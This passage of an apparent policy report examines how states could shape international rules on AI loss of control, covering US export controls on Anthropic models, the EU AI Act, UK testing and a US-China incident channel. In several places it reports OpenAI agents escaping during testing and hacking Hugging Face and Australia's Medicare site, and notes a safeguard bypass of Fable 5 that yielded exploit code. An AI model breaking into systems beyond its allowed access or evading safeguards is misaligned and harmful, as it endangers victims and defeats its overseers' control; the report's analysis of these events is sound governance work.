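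The premise about harm across borders has become easier to defend. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had hacked the website of Medicare, the national health scheme, three months earlier. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government weeks later, on 10 September, through a public mailbox. The Hugging Face break-in involved two American companies, but here the victim was a foreign government that had no say in how OpenAI supervises its agents.

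The premise about governments is weaker, since a government may not speak for the people at risk. People also disagree about what should give a state a say. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blackout episode shows that frontier AI needs global governance* argues that all stakeholders need a seat, but it bases India's claim on the country's many AI users and the data they contribute. This argument from contribution would give little say to a small country with few users, even if an escaped agent could disable its hospitals just as easily as India's. If exposure to harm were the basis instead, the small country would have as good a claim as India.

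Someone could accept any of these claims without the others. For example, they could agree that the United States must help write the rules but see no reason to consult Kenya, or they could think Kenya is entitled to a voice but expect that voice to have no effect on the text.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the United States demonstrated its influence over countries that depend on American AI. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government sent the company a letter imposing export controls, which are national limits on giving foreigners access to goods and technology. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*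 (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could produce the same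 demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and badly wanted the order withdrawn.

The controls lasted 18 days, during which Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models, quick notice of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. On 26 June officials restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June they lifted the controls altogether. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

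America's allies had no part in this settlement. The United Kingdom asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). At that week's G7 summit in France, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said his country would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. But he also talked with other leaders and technology executives about getting access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

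Most leaders concluded that they should depend less on American models. In remarks quoted in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls a similar reaction in 2013, when he was acting US commerce secretary. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had set off a search for European alternatives to American technology, and Kerry says the distrust lasted even after the US government reformed its rules.

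The ban did little practical damage. While it was still in force, Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, pointed out that a comparable OpenAI model remained on sale and that open-source alternatives were only months behind. He also thought it plausible that officials wanted to stop Fable for everyone and used export controls because they were available. If so, the episode is evidence less of American intentions towards allies than of the lack of an American law for halting a model.

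The dispute showed that the American government can take a leading model offline worldwide on the day it decides to. Any rule that requires a halt will need somebody with that power. A government that opposes the United States over a safety standard now has to consider that it could lose access to the models its companies use. A seat in treaty talks would not by itself have kept Fable running in Paris, and because the dispute was about misuse, it is only indirect evidence about rules on loss of control.

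### Models, chips and electricity

Bargaining power depends on who would suffer more, and sooner, if the two sides failed to agree. Frontier models therefore give the state that hosts their developers a strong position. It can cut others off within hours, and a treaty it refuses to join loses most of its effect. But customers who have lost access once look for other suppliers, and Kerry argues that the June order undermined the American government's own plan to get the rest of the world to adopt American AI. The threat to withdraw models also weakens as more good open-weight models become available.

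A few other states have leverage because they could withhold advanced chips or what is needed to make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography systems that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026) says these machines are as vital to the AI boom as the chips of Nvidia, the leading American designer. Taiwan manufactures most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts of the supply chain. A frontier state that lost any of these suppliers would need years to replace it.

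China has used its position as a supplier to win a concession. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers of electronics and weapons need. Within weeks it suspended the new controls under a truce with the United States, which in return suspended an export rule that China disliked.

The Netherlands or Taiwan would find it harder to do this to the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, so each side can hurt the other, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. So far the Dutch government has used its control over ASML's exports mainly to restrict sales to China, at American urging. Withholding chipmaking machines also limits only how many chips developers will have in a few years, not the models they are running now, so it is better suited to bargaining over a lasting treaty than to stopping a dangerous system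 quickly.

Shamir thinks Europe should build up its supply of data centre sites and the electricity to run them. Developers are short of computing power. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened its paying customers' limits at peak hours, and by May it had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from its competitor xAI. A developer that relied on European data centres would have a reason to keep European governments content. Europe currently has little to offer. Clemens Fuest, head of Germany's ifo Institute, puts Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure below 5%, according to DW, and Shamir lists high energy costs, slow planning and fragmented capital markets as obstacles.

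A reader commenting on Shamir's article raises a more basic problem. The June order worked because Anthropic had to obey the American executive, wherever its computers stood. Even if Europe hosted every machine, Washington could still cut off access. The reader is right about access, but a host government can set conditions for the data centres on its soil, such as inspections or incident reports, and can cut their power. Hosting therefore gives a state a veto over what runs on its territory, but no right to have a particular model run there.

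Hosting a data centre also changes a state's bargaining power over time. Before construction, states compete for the investment, and the developer can choose the one that asks least. Afterwards, whoever paid for the buildings and power lines cannot move them. If the developer paid, the host's position improves. If a local company or the state itself built the centre and rents it out, the host may be left with an expensive, empty building when the tenant leaves.

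### Europe's market and its AI Act

The European Union has no developer at the frontier, but it can influence those elsewhere by setting conditions for selling to its several hundred million well-off consumers. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the company is based. Under the Act, officials presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice that independent experts drew up for the European Commission in 2025 lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act still applies to developers that refuse, as Meta did.

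Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. DW puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in June at $47 billion. If a company's turnover for a full year were that high, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion.

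A developer will comply with the EU AI Act as long as the European market is worth more to it than compliance costs. Because training and testing one model is usually cheaper than making a separate one for Europe, a duty that changes how a company trains may also protect people elsewhere. Akbaruddin expects that the Act's influence may spread further than European models do. The Union already writes rules for American companies without the United States' agreement, which is a problem for the strictest version of the claim about effect. However, these rules bind the companies rather than the United States, and only through what the companies sell in Europe.

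This limit is serious for loss of control. OpenAI's agents escaped in July while the company was testing them, and the Commission has little power over a model that a company uses internally and never offers to Europeans. A developer can also release a model later in Europe, or not at all. If the Commission ordered a withdrawal, Europeans would lose access to the model, as happened when the United States cut them off in June. The more European companies rely on frontier models, the less believable the Commission's threat to order a withdrawal will be.

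The frontier state can also retaliate in other areas. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* says the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Canada, which has a smaller market, gave up on a comprehensive AI law in favour of narrower laws, its own computing capacity and coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

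### Britain's testers

The United Kingdom has built its influence on expertise. Its AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards, often before release. Developers take part because they get skilled outside testers and findings that outsiders trust more than the developers' own. The testing also gives the British government early knowledge of what the models can do, which few other governments have.

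Such knowledge matters when negotiators try to turn a principle into a number. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, gave an example from aviation on the New Delhi panel. Officials had to test how an Airbus A380's wake behaves under different conditions before they could set a safe distance behind it. Deciding which AI abilities should trigger a halt will also require measurement, and the states with good measurements are likely to shape the decision.

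This influence has proved fragile. According to Anthropic, the British institute was one of the outside groups that tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The June order still did not exempt the United Kingdom. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, although similar American organisations had it, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift.

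OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra around the same time, so the institute still had some access. But by 25 September there were reports that both companies would withhold new models from it (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The British institute had published unflattering findings about Mythos 5 in August. ITPro does not link these findings to Anthropic's decision to withhold the next version, for which the company had given no reason. But a tester that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. The institute knows how to examine a frontier model but cannot legally demand access to one. The European Commission can, though it has much less experience. Testing would give a state more reliable influence if developers had to pass the tests before they could sell their models.

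### Seats without influence

Akbaruddin, who wants India to have a larger role, warns, "A seat is not the same as influence." He is referring to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries agreed to establish in July. He says the test will be whether its members can shape its priorities or only endorse an agenda set in Beijing. A Canadian policy adviser quoted by BetaKit made the same point about Canada, saying "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development tomorrow.

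Governments may also be seeking influence in the wrong forum. In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) argues that middle powers wrongly assume states are still the main actors, when private companies have already taken that role. Some of her evidence is weak. She notes that Nvidia's market value is close to Germany's annual GDP, but this compares the value of a whole company with one year of a country's output, and neither figure measures power over rules.

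Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, to start by early 2027, which would define how companies report incidents. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which outside auditors would report to a committee of each company's board, not to a public authority.

The June order is good evidence against Newman's argument. A company worth close to a trillion dollars switched off its best product within hours because a government department told it to. Companies now write many of the rules because the American government lets them. This is only partly reassuring for middle powers, which still have to influence either the companies or the government that can command them.

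### What Ireland did without a bomb

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that a state can influence the rules for a dangerous technology without having the technology or even a seat in the negotiations. In 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, began a campaign at the United Nations for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Three years later the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that called for states with nuclear weapons to promise not to hand them over to others, and for states without them to promise not to make or acquire them. These promises became the core of the treaty in 1968. Ireland had no nuclear weapons and did not belong to the Geneva committee that negotiated the text.

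India did belong to that committee, and it argued for stronger duties on the nuclear powers. It did not get them and has never signed the treaty. Ireland, by contrast, had influence without a seat at the main negotiation.

Ireland succeeded largely because the United States and the Soviet Union came to want what it proposed. The two superpowers submitted identical drafts of the treaty in 1967. A small state with a good idea may therefore have a chance of success when the powerful states are already worried. A proposal from a neutral country is also probably easier for each rival to accept than one from the other. Ireland's proposal took ten years, and a similar one on AI might also have to wait, since the American president rejected controls on the AI race in September.

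Other non-nuclear states had more to bargain with, because the treaty would have been worth little to the superpowers if countries capable of building a bomb, such as West Germany, had refused to join. In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, the non-nuclear states got a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a vague commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The nuclear powers still have their weapons, so influence over the text did not guarantee the non-nuclear states the result they wanted.

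Middle powers have something similar to offer on AI. If rules on loss of control will eventually have to cover states that could host a developer fleeing regulation, publish a dangerous model or catch up with the leaders, then the leaders need those states to sign. A promise to refuse such developers, or to stop companies from publishing dangerous weights, is useful even from a country that could never train a frontier model. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued more broadly in New Delhi that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries, and could act if it understood the danger. Those countries do have more combined, but this gives them bargaining power only if they act together, and the June order led several of them to seek access of their own.

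### Building frontier AI to earn a seat

Some people conclude that middle powers should build frontier models themselves. *Capability club* recommends that they pool the costs, since a middle power probably couldn't afford to catch up alone. Its main reason is secure access to the technology, but the idea also appeals to governments that want the frontier states to take them seriously.

The objection to a state developing advanced AI to gain a say in the rules is that it would add a competitor to the race the rules are supposed to slow. The race model implies that a developer far behind the leaders puts no pressure on them, but such a developer also gives them little reason to listen to its government. The level of capability that would give a state a say is therefore close to the level that would make the race more dangerous. The example of the nuclear treaty adds to the problem, because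 if states win concessions by being able to build something dangerous, others have a reason to get close to building it too.

Supporters reply that a new developer in a friendly country would worry the Americans less than a Chinese one does, so the Americans might not cut their precautions in response. That would help with the race but not with accidents, because a cautious ally's AI agents could also escape during testing. Supporters add that the new developer's government could bind it to strict rules from the start, which would make it a model for others and give officials first-hand knowledge. This would be valuable if the government kept to its rules once they made its developer fall behind.

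Another reply is that states would be foolish to leave the technology to two countries when one of them has just shown that it will switch it off. This is a serious argument for having some capacity at home, but that does not require reaching the frontier. Shamir found that cheaper, less capable models could do most of the work Europeans wanted from Fable. Reaching the frontier would also be expensive. Meta plans to spend $125 billion on capital investment this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and Shamir notes that its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A middle power could spend tens of billions without gaining a frontier model or a say in the rules.

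The concern about the race also applies to data centres. A European government that builds one for an American developer eases a shortage of computing power that is holding the leaders back, even though it adds no new competitor. If it wants a say because it fears loss of control, it should at least ask for something in return, such as the right to test what the developer trains there. States that supply chipmaking machines, regulate a large market or test models face less of a conflict between gaining influence and preventing loss of control, because they can gain influence by slowing or checking developers.

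## Rules agreed by the United States and China alone

An agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures and would cover nearly every current frontier developer. The two governments have talked about AI on and off since 2023. By late November 2026, they had launched a dialogue and promised each other a warning line, but had not announced any rules on how companies may train, test or release AI.

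### The case for starting with two

Cooperation is easier in small groups, because each party gets a larger share of the benefit of its own restraint than the players in the Magdeburg experiment did. Quitting is also less tempting in a treaty of two, because a state that leaves should expect its rival to leave as well. If it left a treaty of fifty, it could still benefit from the restraint of the other 49.

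Both states also have reason to fear losing control of AI. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the revival of the talks this spring to both governments' alarm over Anthropic's first Mythos model. But officials saw that model mainly as a cyberweapon, so they were at least as alarmed about misuse as about loss of control.

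Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is close behind may keep racing even when it fears catastrophe enough that the leading state would pause. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks President Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. The American lead may therefore make the United States more willing to talk but China less willing to slow down.

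### What the two governments have agreed

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to American export controls. In public, the United States said it had raised China's misuse of AI, while China said it had protested against American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*).

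That November, in Peru, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their written statement had no procedure attached and covered only that decision. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would go much further. Such an accord would rule out an AI system that analysed radar data and warned a president of incoming missiles, whereas the statement allows one because the president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

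Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that it showed little interest until Mythos appeared. Trump then visited Beijing in May 2026. Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue* reports that on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, answering a press question, said the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's list of results, published two days earlier, included aircraft, beef and rare earths but nothing on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*. The public record of the agreement therefore came from China, and it did not specify what the dialogue would discuss or when it would start. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments'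 summaries of the summit as a whole and found that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

The September summit in Washington produced the firmest results so far. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). After the summit, each government published a list of results, and this time the lists largely matched. Both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in or by November. Neither list included Bessent's limit to national security or a definition of an incident.

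The lists also used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), kept "AI". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference could matter if lawyers ever have to interpret the text. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and under that definition a channel for "super intelligence" incidents would not cover the July agents.

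On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said it would guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two countries' systems, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He also expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This is one government's expectation, and states can exchange practices without adopting them. Nothing in the speech committed either country to test a model. Bessent described the incident channel as still being established, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports.

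Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese summary, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. At the summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

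The evidence for the most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting is a television interview on 20 November, in which Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first applies the agreement to "any military decisions" and then says that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might require a human only at the start of a campaign and let drones choose their own targets after that. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to the stricter version. Even that version would not have applied to the July agents, which belonged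 to a company and were taking a test.

The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to discuss unresolved issues with tariffs and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) described the summit as mainly a setting for the two leaders to meet. The meeting gives them another chance to put an agreement on AI in writing, but they would have to divide their time between AI and trade.

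The talks depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem while the two of them were running things, according to The Straits Times. Trump has two years left in office, and the first dialogue lapsed when the American presidency changed hands. The dispute over chips could also disrupt the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. McGuire thinks the two countries may be unable to achieve much more together than they did in September.

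### How the incident channel would work

Each of the September lists has only one sentence on the incident channel, so any account of how it would work has to rely on officials' remarks and experts' proposals.

A government has to learn of an incident before it can warn anyone. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents at home before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Events this summer support his point. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were behind an attack that had ended a week earlier, and it did not tell the Australian government about a June intrusion until September. A hotline between the two governments could not have carried either warning sooner, because OpenAI had not yet given one.

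The next step is to decide whether the incident calls for a message. Bessent's test was whether the incident threatened national security. Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The following table applies these tests to two real incidents and an imaginary one.

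| Proposed trigger | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | An OpenAI agent hacks Australia's Medicare website | An American company's agents copy files from a Chinese port operator, without damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to national security (Bessent) | Arguable | Probably not, for either party | China would say yes, the United States might say no |
| Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Yes | No | Yes |
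| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Probably not | No |

The lack of a shared definition would do the most damage in the case of the port. Suppose the United States uses Chan's test and China uses Triolo's. American officials learn of the break-in, see that it has harmed nothing, and send no message. Chinese officials find intruders working from American servers at inhuman speed and hiding their tracks, yet they hear nothing on the line that the two presidents set up for this purpose. They might reasonably conclude that the intrusion is deliberate. The channel makes things worse in this case, because without it nobody would have expected a message.

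If the threshold were so low that every unauthorised login by an agent required a message, officials would receive so many messages that they might miss an important one. They would also have to tell a rival about each failure by their own country's companies, which would give them a reason to look less hard for failures.

It is also unclear who would send the message, because neither September list names an agency at either end. Triolo expects technical staff to run the channel, in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. The channel probably needs both technical staff and senior officials. Engineers can tell each other which connections to block, but a promise that no attack is under way means little unless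 it comes from someone senior enough to know.

To help the receiver protect itself, a message would need to say which addresses the agents are using, which software flaws they exploit, and whether they have copied themselves elsewhere. But the July agents used flaws that nobody had known about, and a government that described such a flaw to a rival would enable the rival to use it in attacks until someone fixed the software. A detailed message could also reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Triolo says that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Until they settle that, a cautious official will probably send the minimum, perhaps a time, a list of addresses and a statement that the activity is accidental.

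A government told that an AI incident was an accident may have trouble believing it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that agents getting into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. A denial is more convincing if it comes with details an attacker would want to keep secret, such as how to shut the agents out, but those are also the riskiest details to share.

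Neither list specifies what the receiver must do. At a minimum, it would need to acknowledge the message, warn the operators of the affected systems and refrain from retaliating while it checks the explanation. Even a reply is not assured between these two countries. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

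The first message might also come from the victim's side, as the first warning did in July. The victim's government would then use the channel to ask, for example, whether the agents belong to an American company, and the other government would need a deadline for replying. OpenAI took four days to answer that question when both sets of evidence were in one country.

### Comparison with the 1963 hotline

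Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) argues that the comparison is only partly apt, because both sides in 1963 understood what a nuclear incident looked like, while there is no shared definition of an AI incident.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the original hotline, a teleprinter link, in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. Their memorandum specified the cable route, the backup radio link and the equipment at each end, and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its own leader. Under the memorandum, the link was for use "in time of emergency", but it did not define which incidents qualified, so the leaders decided for themselves.

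The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union worked partly because each side could check much of what the other told it. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership why, and Soviet forces in the area could watch where the aircraft went. If the United States told China that an AI agent had escaped by accident, China would have no similar way to check the agent's purpose.

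A closer model for the AI channel is the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each also promised to make every effort to render the weapon harmless, and to act in a way that reduced the chance of misinterpretation. Their hotline had been running for eight years before this agreement defined which incidents to report. This suggests that the United States and China could open a line now and define an incident later, though AI companies may move too fast for them to wait eight years.

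The events that would trigger the 1971 agreement were also easier to define. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that governments own and count, and an unexplained detonation is hard to mistake for anything else. An AI agent that breaks into a server looks much like a human hacker, and the government of the country where the agent originated may not know it exists.

### Two authors for everyone's rules

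Some governments outside the talks worry that they will have to live with whatever the two powers decide. The Tribune calls the channel "a duopoly's switchboard" and warns that a dialogue about stability between two capitals could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. Neither country signed the September declaration in which other governments called for human control of AI. Critics can also cite China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, who said on 23 October that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", as reported in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

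The agreements between the United States and China so far impose nothing on anyone else, and Trump's opposition to global regulation makes a joint rulebook unlikely for now. The more realistic danger is that their definitions will become the standard. If they agree on what counts as an incident, or on the capability threshold at which a duty begins, companies in both countries will build their reporting and testing around those terms. Those companies develop nearly all the leading models, so it would be hard for a later treaty to adopt different terms. The Tribune therefore advises India to influence both definitions before the two powers present them to the world as settled. It also thinks India has some leverage, because the United States and China compete for its market.

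The strongest form of the objection is that other countries are entitled to a say in rules that affect them. When an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare system, it put Australians at risk, but Australia has no place in the US-China dialogue. If two governments define what counts as an incident, they will naturally describe harm to their own countries, as Triolo's trigger does.

The usual reply is that two states can start and others can join later. China's foreign ministry has suggested something close to this, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and saying the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, is a good precedent. The United States, the Soviet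 Union and the United Kingdom negotiated it in Moscow in less than two weeks and then opened it to all states. More than 100 have joined. Negotiating with all of them would have taken far longer, and the three powers responsible for almost all the tests might have lost interest.

But the states that joined later could not change the treaty on their own, because any amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three original ones. France and China, the states whose membership would have mattered most, stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. Letting states join later can therefore bring in the states that a treaty needs to cover if the terms suit them, but it does not by itself give them a say in those terms.

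The United States and China could partly meet the objection without giving up much. They could publish their definition of an incident in draft and invite comments. They could also promise states that join later a vote on changes to the capability thresholds, since these will need frequent revision as models improve. This would reduce each power's control over the text, and the United States in particular has shown no sign of wanting that. Without such a promise, a government that joins is accepting rules that others wrote, even if the rules are good.

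### What a bilateral deal leaves uncovered

A bilateral deal would leave third countries without a right to a warning. If AI agents from a Chinese or American laboratory escaped into a Brazilian power company's network, neither government would have to tell Brazil under the deal. A short clause could require each party to notify any state whose systems are affected. This would do the two powers little harm beyond embarrassment.

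A deal between the two countries alone would also not allow inspection of every data centre that Chinese companies use. These companies rent computing power in data centres outside China, and the American chip restrictions of 16 November cover such centres, according to AsiaOne. China could order its companies to follow an agreed rule wherever they train AI, but neither Chinese nor American inspectors could enter a data centre in a third country without that country's consent.

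Developers in other countries would face no new duties under a deal between the United States and China, and this gap will matter more as they catch up. The deal would therefore need a plan for bringing in other states before their developers reach the agreed capability threshold, because joining later would require a state to restrain a company that had just become valuable.

Published models would be the hardest for the two countries to control. The United States and China could forbid their companies to release the weights of a dangerous model, and this would greatly reduce such releases because those companies build most of the leading open-weight models. But a company in a third country could still publish one, and a ban would not affect the models already in circulation.

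## Rules set by a coalition of allies or of middle powers

A group of states could adopt rules on loss of control without waiting for the United States and China to agree. The United States could lead a coalition of its allies, who would get American chips and models if they adopted common safety standards. Or middle powers could form a coalition and set conditions for American and Chinese companies that want to do business with them. Either coalition would leave out at least one frontier state, so its success depends on what its members can withhold from outsiders and how long they can keep withholding it.

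### What three AI executives proposed in Évian

On 17 June 2026 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, ended its summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, with a closed lunch for leaders and about a dozen technology executives. Three heads of American AI companies spoke there about international cooperation and asked for different things.

The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, which lets approved users run a model on controlled terms. He also wanted them to exclude China from trade in chips and critical components, and to work together on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. The article relies on people who spoke anonymously to CNBC.

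In remarks quoted in Axios' *New global order* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies.

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards, provide expert analysis of what models can do, and give governments a place to cooperate. In his quoted remarks, he does not put the United States in charge. The forum would presumably have to include China at some point, since standards that China rejects can hardly be globally accepted. But Axios also reports that Altman and two other men urged Western powers to keep democracies ahead in AI.

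Only Amodei named something that members would receive, so only his proposal offers much to a government that cares little about safety. The risks he reportedly listed at the lunch did not include loss of control, but he included it in an essay published that month, according to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), a Toda Peace Institute commentary. In the essay, Amodei wants outside testers to examine every model above a compute threshold, and governments to have the power to block those that pose an unacceptable risk.

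The other leaders responded warmly at the meeting but made no binding commitments. Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, and other non-American leaders acknowledged that it "certainly could play the lead role" on standards. This account comes from Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs for OpenAI and favors US leadership. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reports that the leaders also unanimously agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models.

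The other six members were willing to accept American leadership to get American models, but they did not trust it. Five days before the leaders met, the United States had forced Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six were "quite annoyed and upset". The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, The Indian Express reports, while several of their governments were already spending heavily to depend less on the United States.

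### Chips in return for safety rules

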